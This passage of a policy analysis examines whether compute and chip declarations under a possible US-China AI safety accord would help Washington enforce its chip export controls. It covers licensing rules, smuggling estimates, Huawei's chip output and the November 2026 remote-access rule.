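# Would AI Compute and Chip Disclosures Help the United States Enforce Export Controls on China?

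## What do US chip controls restrict, and what might an AI accord ask China to declare?

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. The US company Nvidia designs the largest share of these chips. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the most capable ones. Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules.

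Other policies address the dangers of AI itself, such as its use in cyberattacks or a loss of human control over it. If the United States and China agreed to limit those dangers, each would want to know how much compute the other has and how it is used. An accord might therefore require declarations, in which each party reports on its own data centres, chips or large training runs. Declarations made for safety purposes would also give Washington information that its export enforcers want.

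The worry is that declarations would show Washington which of its controls bind and expose how restricted computing power still reaches Chinese users. A control binds if it leaves China with less computing capacity than it would otherwise have. If Chinese companies have made up for a missing chip with domestic ones, the control on that chip does not bind, and Washington might tighten it, move it to another point in the supply chain or drop it. Some restricted computing power reaches Chinese users by diversion, when someone sends a lawfully exported chip on to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. Some reaches them by remote access, when a company uses chips in another country's data centre over a network and never imports them.

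Either claim can be true without the other, because they require different information. A few large numbers might be enough to judge which controls constrain China, but tracing a supply route requires details such as chip models, serial numbers, dates and owners. Both also depend on what the rules forbid at the time, and the rules have changed direction more than once.

### Chip thresholds, 2022 to 2025

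The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading training chips, exceeded both. The rule also restricted the machinery for making advanced chips, to slow China's development of a substitute. The US government also claims authority over certain chips that foreign factories make with US technology, which allows it to control Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

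Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits by exchanging data more slowly. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule dropped the test of data-exchange speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance relative to chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

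TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast with half the bits, so its TPP stays the same. Analysts who add up chips of different kinds usually count in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, or about 15,800 TPP. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory and networking, which often limit how much of its peak speed a chip delivers in practice. The main threshold of 2023 was 4,800 TPP, less than a third of an H100's.

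Nvidia built another compliant chip, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and sales stopped. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August it settled on taking 15 per cent of the revenue in return. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

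### Licensed H200s and China's own limits

The H200 combines the processor of an H100 with more memory, so by TPP it counts as one H100e. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS (2026) limits that review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

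*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sets out the conditions attached to the licences. An exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders, and that total shipments to China will stay within 50 per cent of equivalent shipments to US users. It must also identify downstream users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely, and restrict resale. The chips pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which allows Washington to collect a 25 per cent tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s. They doubt that anyone could audit the conditions once the chips are in China, where owners can redirect them and use shell companies to hide their identity. An honest inventory would provide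 some of the information that such an audit would lack.

Far fewer chips than that reached the mainland. In July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" had arrived in China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing began approving imports case by case in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each approved company had a US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tang and Tran write that China has also required some buyers to take a minimum quantity of Chinese chips as a condition of approval, and has told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they strictly need them.

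The latest figures are from November, by which time Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not say why shipments had stopped.

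These numbers are hard to reconcile, so the public count is poor even for chips that moved under licence. If that $2.4 billion had covered the whole Hong Kong stock of 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have sold them for $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. By Kessler's account, large deliveries before the summer are unlikely. Either the figure of 600,000 is too high, or most of the stock arrived or entered Nvidia's accounts after October.

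China's import limits also complicate the claim that US controls are binding. If a declaration at the end of 2026 showed few H200s on the mainland, US officials could not conclude that US licensing had kept them out, because China's limits would produce the same number.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A data centre in a third country could therefore lawfully import Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a Chinese customer.

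The Biden administration had tried a broader approach in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set out worldwide licensing tiers and a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Its replacement came into force on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the provisions. The central one requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world in some cases. It applies if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country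 under a US arms embargo, such as China. Compute is significant above 12,000,000 TPP, roughly the capacity of 760 H100s. Operators must add up capacity across sites they have linked to work as one.

The rule restricts the chip and its intended use. BIS has not declared that renting out computing time is an export, and Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing the old position without overturning it. But the control still applies after the sale, so an operator that bought chips for local customers and later turned them over to a Chinese client above the threshold would need a licence for the change. Data centres that already served such clients have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

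A second provision addresses diversion by requiring a licence for advanced chips to enter, or change hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Many companies headquartered in the US are exempt, but their suppliers must report the transactions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also tightens the conditions under which foreign chip factories may treat a customer's advanced design as something other than a restricted data-centre chip. Chinese designers could use that route to have their own AI chips made abroad. Finally, the rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

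John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed all this in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Much of the argument over disclosure depends on that sequence, in which Washington learns of a route around the controls and then writes a rule against it.

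The text is not final. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also says that some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users are "contestable". A Chinese company that declared capacity it had rented in 2025 could not be sure how BIS would treat it. The rule was still in force on 3 December, when Gonzalez (2026) described it in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*. The main routes to compute at that time were as follows.

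| Route to compute for a Chinese company | US rule in early December 2026 | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Import Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Presumption of denial | None needed while the US refuses |
| Import H200s | Case-by-case licence | Beijing restricts imports; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rent chips in a third country | Licence for the chips above 12,000,000 TPP | Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 |
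| Obtain chips through a dealer in one of the five added countries | Licence for the dealer's own import, and a ban on unlicensed onward sale | Enforcement depends on finding the chips |
| Buy advanced Chinese-made chips | BIS warned in May 2025 that selling or using chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910 series without its authorisation risks enforcement, because their makers had probably breached US controls | US controls on chipmaking tools hold back supply |

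### Four things a party could declare

An accord could ask China to declare its national total of AI compute, a list of sites, an inventory of chips, a record of training runs, or some combination of these. They differ in how hard they would be for China to produce and how much they would reveal.

A national total is a single figure for the computing capacity under a country's control, probably in H100e. An accord that capped each side's capacity or its growth would need this figure as a baseline. The parties would have to agree on what to count. A Chinese company's rented cluster in Malaysia could count towards China's total, Malaysia's or neither. The H200s in Hong Kong are also hard to assign, since US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China while Beijing controls the chips' entry to the mainland separately. The parties could also split the total, for instance into Chinese and foreign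 chips, and the other side would learn more from each split.

A declaration of sites would list data centres above some size, with the location, operator and perhaps electrical capacity of each. Electrical capacity gives a rough idea of the number of chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. The same site could run a different number of Chinese chips, and one could not tell from its capacity alone which kind it used.

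An inventory lists chips by model, quantity and location, and possibly by serial number. It is the most sensitive of the four for China, because the model name alone can show that a chip should not be there. For example, a Blackwell chip has no ordinary licensed route to a mainland data centre. With a serial number, an investigator could check the manufacturer's sales records for the chip's first buyer.

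Training runs are the activity that a safety accord would most likely govern. A party might report every run above a certain number of operations, with its dates, its location and the hardware it used. A run on 10,000 H100s that lasts 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A reader who knows the number of operations and the duration can calculate the minimum computing capacity that the developer must have had, even if the report leaves out the chips.

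A declaration is a party's own statement. The other side verifies it by testing whether it is correct and complete. If China declared a site with 20,000 chips, inspectors could visit and count a sample to help check whether the declaration was correct. But even visiting every declared site would not show whether the declaration was complete. Detecting under-declaration, meaning chips or sites that a party has left out, requires other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity data or sales records, or a right to visit undeclared places.

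This distinction matters for export controls because verification can reveal more than the declaration did. China might declare only a total, but an inspector who came to confirm it would still see the maker's name on the boards. A government's intelligence gain from an accord is whatever it learns beyond whether the other side complies, and the total for any design includes the gain from both the declaration and the checks. Even an unverified declaration could expose the party that makes it, because American analysts could compare it with what they already know and use any mismatch to decide where to look.

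### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Neither the United States nor China has announced an agreement that requires compute declarations, and what they have agreed to is much more limited.

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* recounts that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US administration. Talks resumed at the May 2026 Beijing summit, although at first only China announced a new dialogue as a formal result.

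In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". "Super intelligence" was by then the administration's term for AI. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry published a one-page statement with equally little detail (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said the Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

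Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A summary by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), adds an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not list them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments by US companies to the US government, not a treaty with China.

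Declaring chip stocks would be a large step from here. The Asia Society's analysts expect one or two years of work to produce expert channels and a few narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, rather than a single arms-control treaty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a position that is hard to reconcile with allowing inspectors into data centres.

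If the talks did get that far, the people in charge would be familiar with export controls. Bessent leads the trade negotiations that the Dialogue grew out of, and he worked on the incident channel before the September summit. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The Treasury therefore talks to Beijing about AI risk and also helped write the newest chip control, so a promise to keep accord data away from enforcement would have to hold within one department.

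## What would declared totals tell Washington about which controls work?

American researchers already estimate how much compute China has, so a declared total would help Washington only where it improved on their figures. The most detailed public count is *AI Chip Owners*, a database that the US research institute Epoch AI builds from chip sellers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The count includes Huawei's Ascend chips and the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US rules, but excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

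Customs records suggest a larger share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. Customs officers record goods regardless of who owns them, so this method may catch some smuggled servers that an ownership count misses.

The same records can also expose a smuggling route. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese officials publish trade statistics for ordinary economic reasons, and American analysts already search them for restricted chips.

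Nobody outside the US government knows how much better its secret estimates are than public ones. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, expresses hope that Washington "secretly maintains a credible estimate". At least one public body relies on the same data as everyone else. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's figures to compare national computing capacity, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, and left China out of their chart of planned projects because they lacked information.

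### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling is the least certain part of China's compute total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the low figure is right, most smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or investigation. If the high figure is right, China has obtained more compute through smuggling than from lawful imports and domestic production combined.

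Epoch combined two methods. Its diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged schemes in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 280,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of that, one involving servers from the US company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

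The resale estimate starts from China's grey market, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could range from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

The biggest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's median estimate is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote puts the top at 60. Suppose investigators and journalists have found 150,000 H100e that reached China. The true total would be about 190,000 if they detect 80 per cent of smuggling, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records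 and judged that its own findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips".

Two other estimates overlap with Epoch's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that work to project smuggling in 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversions.

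| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS one and all three groups draw on much of the same press reporting. The groups differ mainly over which chips smugglers carried. Epoch assumes that they carried more H100s and H200s in 2024 than CNAS did, and that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Epoch says the way it averaged the results of its two methods narrows the interval.

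### Subtracting the chips that Washington can explain

A declared total would offer a third method. US analysts could take the total, remove the chips that China imported lawfully and those it made, and treat the remainder as smuggled:

smuggled stock = declared total − legal imports − domestic production

Epoch AI estimates that nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling equals about a quarter of what China had lawfully imported or made by the end of 2025, so lawful imports and domestic production total about 1.2 million H100e. If China declared 1.86 million, subtracting that total would leave 660,000, the same as Epoch's median.

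Any error in the figures that analysts subtract from the declared total changes their estimate of the smuggled stock by the same amount. If China's legal and domestic chips really came to 1.4 million H100e, the smuggled stock would be 460,000, so a 17 per cent error in the first figure would produce a 30 per cent error in the second. Independent errors partly cancel, however. If analysts knew legal imports to within 100,000 H100e and domestic production to within 300,000, the combined error would be √(100,000² + 300,000²), or about 316,000, and the smuggled stock would lie between roughly 340,000 and 980,000. That range is less than half as wide as Epoch's, so an honest total would significantly improve US intelligence even if analysts had only a rough estimate of Chinese factories' output.

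The figures China has already released are not enough to calculate the smuggled stock. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a national capacity of 788 exaflops by June 2025, from data released at a Chinese computing conference. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers, so this is about 800,000 H100e. The market research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100e. Subtracting 1.2 million H100e from that gives a smuggled stock of minus 150,000. The Chinese figures may leave out chips that companies have bought but not yet installed, or Epoch may have overestimated what Chinese factories made, but nobody can tell without knowing the rules used for counting.

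An accord would have to set those rules, starting with the unit of measurement. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares an official Chinese target of 300 exaflops with 8,840 exaflops for the leading US AI developers. It counts each H100 as 4,000 trillion operations a second, about four times the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. Unless the Chinese planners counted the same way, part of the paper's thirtyfold gap is a difference in units.

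The choice of which places to count could matter even more. Counting the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would add almost as much to the total as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. Rented chips raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance was arranging to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, or some 90,000 H100e.

### Two unknowns in one number

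Washington has good information about legal imports, because Nvidia reports its sales and BIS issues the licences. It knows much less about Huawei's output. The House Select Committee on the CCP repeats an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI, in a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans, put 2025 production at 800,000. If the 600,000 chips between the two estimates were all Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's leading model in 2025, they would equal about 460,000 H100e.

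A national total combines two quantities that Washington is uncertain about, domestic production and smuggling. An unexpectedly high total could mean that smugglers had evaded the ban on chips, or that China had found ways round the controls on the machinery and memory it needs to make its own. US officials would want to respond differently in each case. They could not tell from the total alone which had happened, but they could if it were split into Chinese and foreign chips.

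The subtraction also becomes less useful as China makes more chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, nearly three-quarters of China's total legal and domestic stock a year earlier. A 20 per cent error in that figure would change the estimate of smuggling by about 175,000 H100e.

Even a perfect total would not show how much compute China could have had without the controls, and whether a control binds depends on that comparison. CSIS argues that national totals are the wrong measure because China only needs to concentrate enough chips in one place for a single developer to keep up with American ones. Measuring in H100e also overstates what Chinese chips can do in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, so developers get less work out of the same nominal capacity.

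A Chinese government that wanted to conceal smuggling could declare about 1.2 million H100e, the amount that American analysts can already explain, leaving a remainder of zero. Ownership data would not be enough to refute the declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's data to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unidentified owners. But American prosecutors have documented enough shipments to make a remainder of zero hard to believe, so Washington would conclude that China was hiding something but would not know how much.

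Satellite images offer only a partial check on the domestic share. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment in the images, then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time. This gave 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building's opening from signs such as moving fans and parked cars, and projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

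The images do not show which chips are inside, so the site estimate depends on the estimate of Huawei's sales and cannot be used to test it independently. A declared chip count for the campus could provide an independent test.

### What a list of models would add

Washington would not need the subtraction for a chip that no one could lawfully have sent to China. If an accord required totals by model, the declaration could directly show part of the smuggled stock.

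| Chip | Lawful route to the mainland | What a declared stock would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | Open sale until the rule of October 2023 | Legal up to the number Nvidia sold |
| Nvidia H20 | Open sale until April 2025, licences later | Legal up to the number Nvidia sold |
| Nvidia H100 | No ordinary route since 2022 | Almost certainly smuggled |
| Nvidia H200 | Licences since January 2026 | Smuggled if it arrived earlier; otherwise depends on licence records |
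| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | None | Smuggled |
| Huawei Ascend | Domestic | Shows factory output, perhaps with smuggled parts |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025 and that around half were Blackwells. Each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so the Blackwells alone would make up about 350,000 H100e, more than half of Epoch's median estimate of 660,000. If China declared its Blackwells honestly, Washington would have a minimum figure for smuggling that didn't depend on assumptions about detection rates or Huawei's factories.

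A list of chip models would also improve the subtraction. CSIS counts 790,000 A800s and H800s in China but does not separate them. An A800 has a little under a third of an H100's computing speed, while an H800 matches the H100. The 790,000 chips could therefore equal anywhere from 250,000 to 790,000 H100e. The difference between those two figures is close to the size of the estimated smuggled stock.

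China might declare its H100s as H800s to avoid admitting that it has H100s. Nvidia's sales figures would reveal this only if China declared more H800s than the company had sold, so an inspector might have to look at the boards. The H200 licences create a similar problem, because an H200 on the mainland is no longer evidence of smuggling in itself. A list of models becomes less useful for detecting smuggling as the United States licenses more of them.

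Even a complete list would show US officials only the scale of the smuggling and which generation of chips was involved, not who bought the chips or which dealers supplied them.

### Ascend chips, factory yields and memory

US analysts could use the Ascend counts to judge how well controls further up the supply chain work. AI chips need logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Most also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic dies and feed them data quickly. The United States restricts China's access to both, and to the machines that make them.

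Many of Huawei's logic dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The US government has barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the Chinese design company Sophgo ordered nearly three million such dies as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei obtained over two million through shell companies.

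The number of dies Huawei obtained from Taiwan determines how many China's own factories must have made. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs by March 2026. A 910B holds one logic die and a 910C holds two, so those chips needed about 2.4 million. If Huawei obtained nearly three million dies from Taiwan, it could have built all of those chips without any Chinese dies. If it obtained two million, at least 400,000 came from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The public evidence does not show whether the controls on SMIC's machinery were working or Huawei had not yet needed many dies from SMIC.

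A larger declared count would resolve some of this. Suppose China reported 2.5 million 910Cs. At two dies per chip, Huawei would have needed five million dies, of which SMIC must have made at least two million. A standard silicon wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of that size, so if analysts believed SMIC had processed 50,000 wafers for Huawei, they could infer that at least half of the four million dies it attempted had worked. That proportion is the yield, which Chinese manufacturers keep secret because it shows how well a factory works. Analysts would need an independent estimate of the number of wafers, since a low yield on many wafers can produce as many working dies as a high yield on few.

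CSIS expects China to keep its yields and manufacturing capacity secret for as long as it is the weaker side. If China had to declare its Ascend chips by model and year, it would lose some of that secrecy, even if the accord did not mention factories.

Memory is the tighter constraint now. Epoch AI estimates that before a US control took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one or two million Ascend chips. It expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two variants. The 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies make in quantity, while the 950DT needs HBM. Epoch breaks down production in 2026 as follows.

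| Ascend chip | Memory source | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Counts by variant would reveal all of this, which a single figure of 1.5 million Ascends would conceal. If China declared 600,000 950DTs, nearly double Epoch's estimate, that would mean either that Chinese memory makers had advanced faster than expected or that smugglers were bringing in far more HBM. Analysts already disagree about China's domestic HBM supply. The House Select Committee on the CCP writes that CXMT, China's main memory maker, has not reached mass production of HBM and that China has "virtually no domestic supply". Epoch credits CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, with enough HBM for the 240,000 chips in the table.

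Two declarations a year apart would reveal more than one. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, compared with almost 4 per cent in 2026. If Ascend production fell in 2027 as the stockpile ran out, US officials would have good evidence that the memory control was limiting production. If production kept rising, they would know that Huawei had found another supply of memory and could estimate its size.

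### When a declaration becomes an admission

Owning an Ascend chip is legal in China, but BIS treats using one as a possible breach of US law. Its May 2025 guidance applied a long-standing rule, General Prohibition Ten. The rule forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use or service an item subject to US export rules while knowing that someone broke those rules in supplying it. BIS suspects that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made in breach of the rules because they depend on American technology at some stage of design or production. Users without authorisation risk fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse or test it.

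A declaration's value as an admission would depend on its detail. A national count of Ascend chips would not identify any user, but a list of sites with each one's operator and chip model would show BIS who was using the chips and where. BIS would still have to prove that the operator knew of an earlier breach, and it could cite its own published guidance as a warning.

Huawei advertises its Ascend clusters, so such a declaration would add little to what BIS can already read. Other companies have more to lose. Alibaba, for example, has shares on a US exchange and was among the buyers Washington approved for H200s. If it declared a large stock of Ascend 910Cs, BIS could cite that in refusing a later licence, without bringing a case. China's commerce ministry has also warned that anyone who helps carry out the guidance may break Chinese law, which could make companies wary of supplying the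 data even to an official Chinese survey.

### Do better estimates lead to tighter controls?

The case against disclosure assumes that Washington tightens a control when it learns that the control leaks. The response to the discovery of the TSMC dies fits that assumption. Within three months, BIS issued a rule requiring chip factories to check more carefully who is ordering a design and why. CNAS recommends that US intelligence agencies gather information on the scale and locations of chip smuggling and pass it to BIS "to aid enforcement". But it also describes BIS as under-resourced, with a budget of $191 million in 2025, so better information alone would not have produced many more investigations.

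Estimates of Chinese capacity also featured in the argument over the H20. In April 2025 IFP called on BIS to block pending orders for 1.3 million of the chips. US law allows the government to remove a control when "foreign availability" makes it ineffective, meaning that the buyer can get enough comparable goods elsewhere. IFP argued that Huawei had the parts for only about a million 910Cs, so China could not replace the H20s. It also cited Tencent's own account of training a model as evidence that the company had probably built a larger H20 cluster than US rules allowed. Shortly afterwards Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted the chip, though officials had probably decided to do so before IFP published.

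Three months later the administration reversed it, with no public sign that its estimate of Chinese capacity had changed. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had to resume sales so that China would resume shipping materials that American supply chains needed. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued instead that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had already called the controls a failure, citing the growth of Chinese competitors. Sacks and Huang both used evidence of China's progress to argue for selling more.

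That argument had more influence over the H200. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that US officials expected Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and that they saw less risk in selling H200s because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Six months earlier, officials had estimated 200,000 for 2025. The two figures cover different years, and stockpiled dies and memory may explain part of the increase. Still, Washington sharply raised its estimate of Chinese output and loosened its controls.

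Opponents of selling H200s to China relied on low estimates of Chinese chip production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, which implies that Huawei is starting from below 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI puts the figure at nearly 4 per cent in 2026. CFR concludes that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. The House Select Committee on the CCP agrees that China is far behind and objects to the export licences because they would help it through the shortage.

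A declaration that showed high Ascend output would lead some officials to push harder for selling Nvidia chips to compete with Huawei, and others to push harder for tighter limits on the machinery and memory that Huawei uses. Similarly, evidence of a large stock of smuggled chips might persuade one administration to hire more investigators and another to license more chips. Epoch AI notes that the H20 ban increased the incentive to smuggle and that grey-market demand appeared to fall when the United States first lifted the ban.

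The SCALE Act, a bill in Congress that the Select Committee supports, would limit US chip exports according to what China can produce, so that China could not import advanced American chips for which it has no domestic alternative at scale. Under such a law, a Chinese declaration of Ascend output could directly affect how many Nvidia chips China was allowed to buy. If China wanted the chips, it would have a reason to overstate its production, and US officials could not trust even a high number.

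## What would inventories and training records reveal about smuggling and overseas access?

To prosecute a dealer, refuse a licence or add a company to the Entity List, US officials need facts about particular shipments, including who bought the chips and where they ended up. Even an accurate estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China would not identify the smugglers. American records usually cover the original sale, but it is much harder to find out what happened to the chips abroad. An inventory or a record of training runs could help officials do that.

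### How investigators build a diversion case

Much of the evidence comes from routine paperwork. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details electronically, and BIS and customs officers can search the filings. BIS also has companies' licence applications, which list quantities and end users. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that these records show what a buyer has received over time but not what it still has. Investigators therefore look for discrepancies between the records and the equipment at the buyer's premises.

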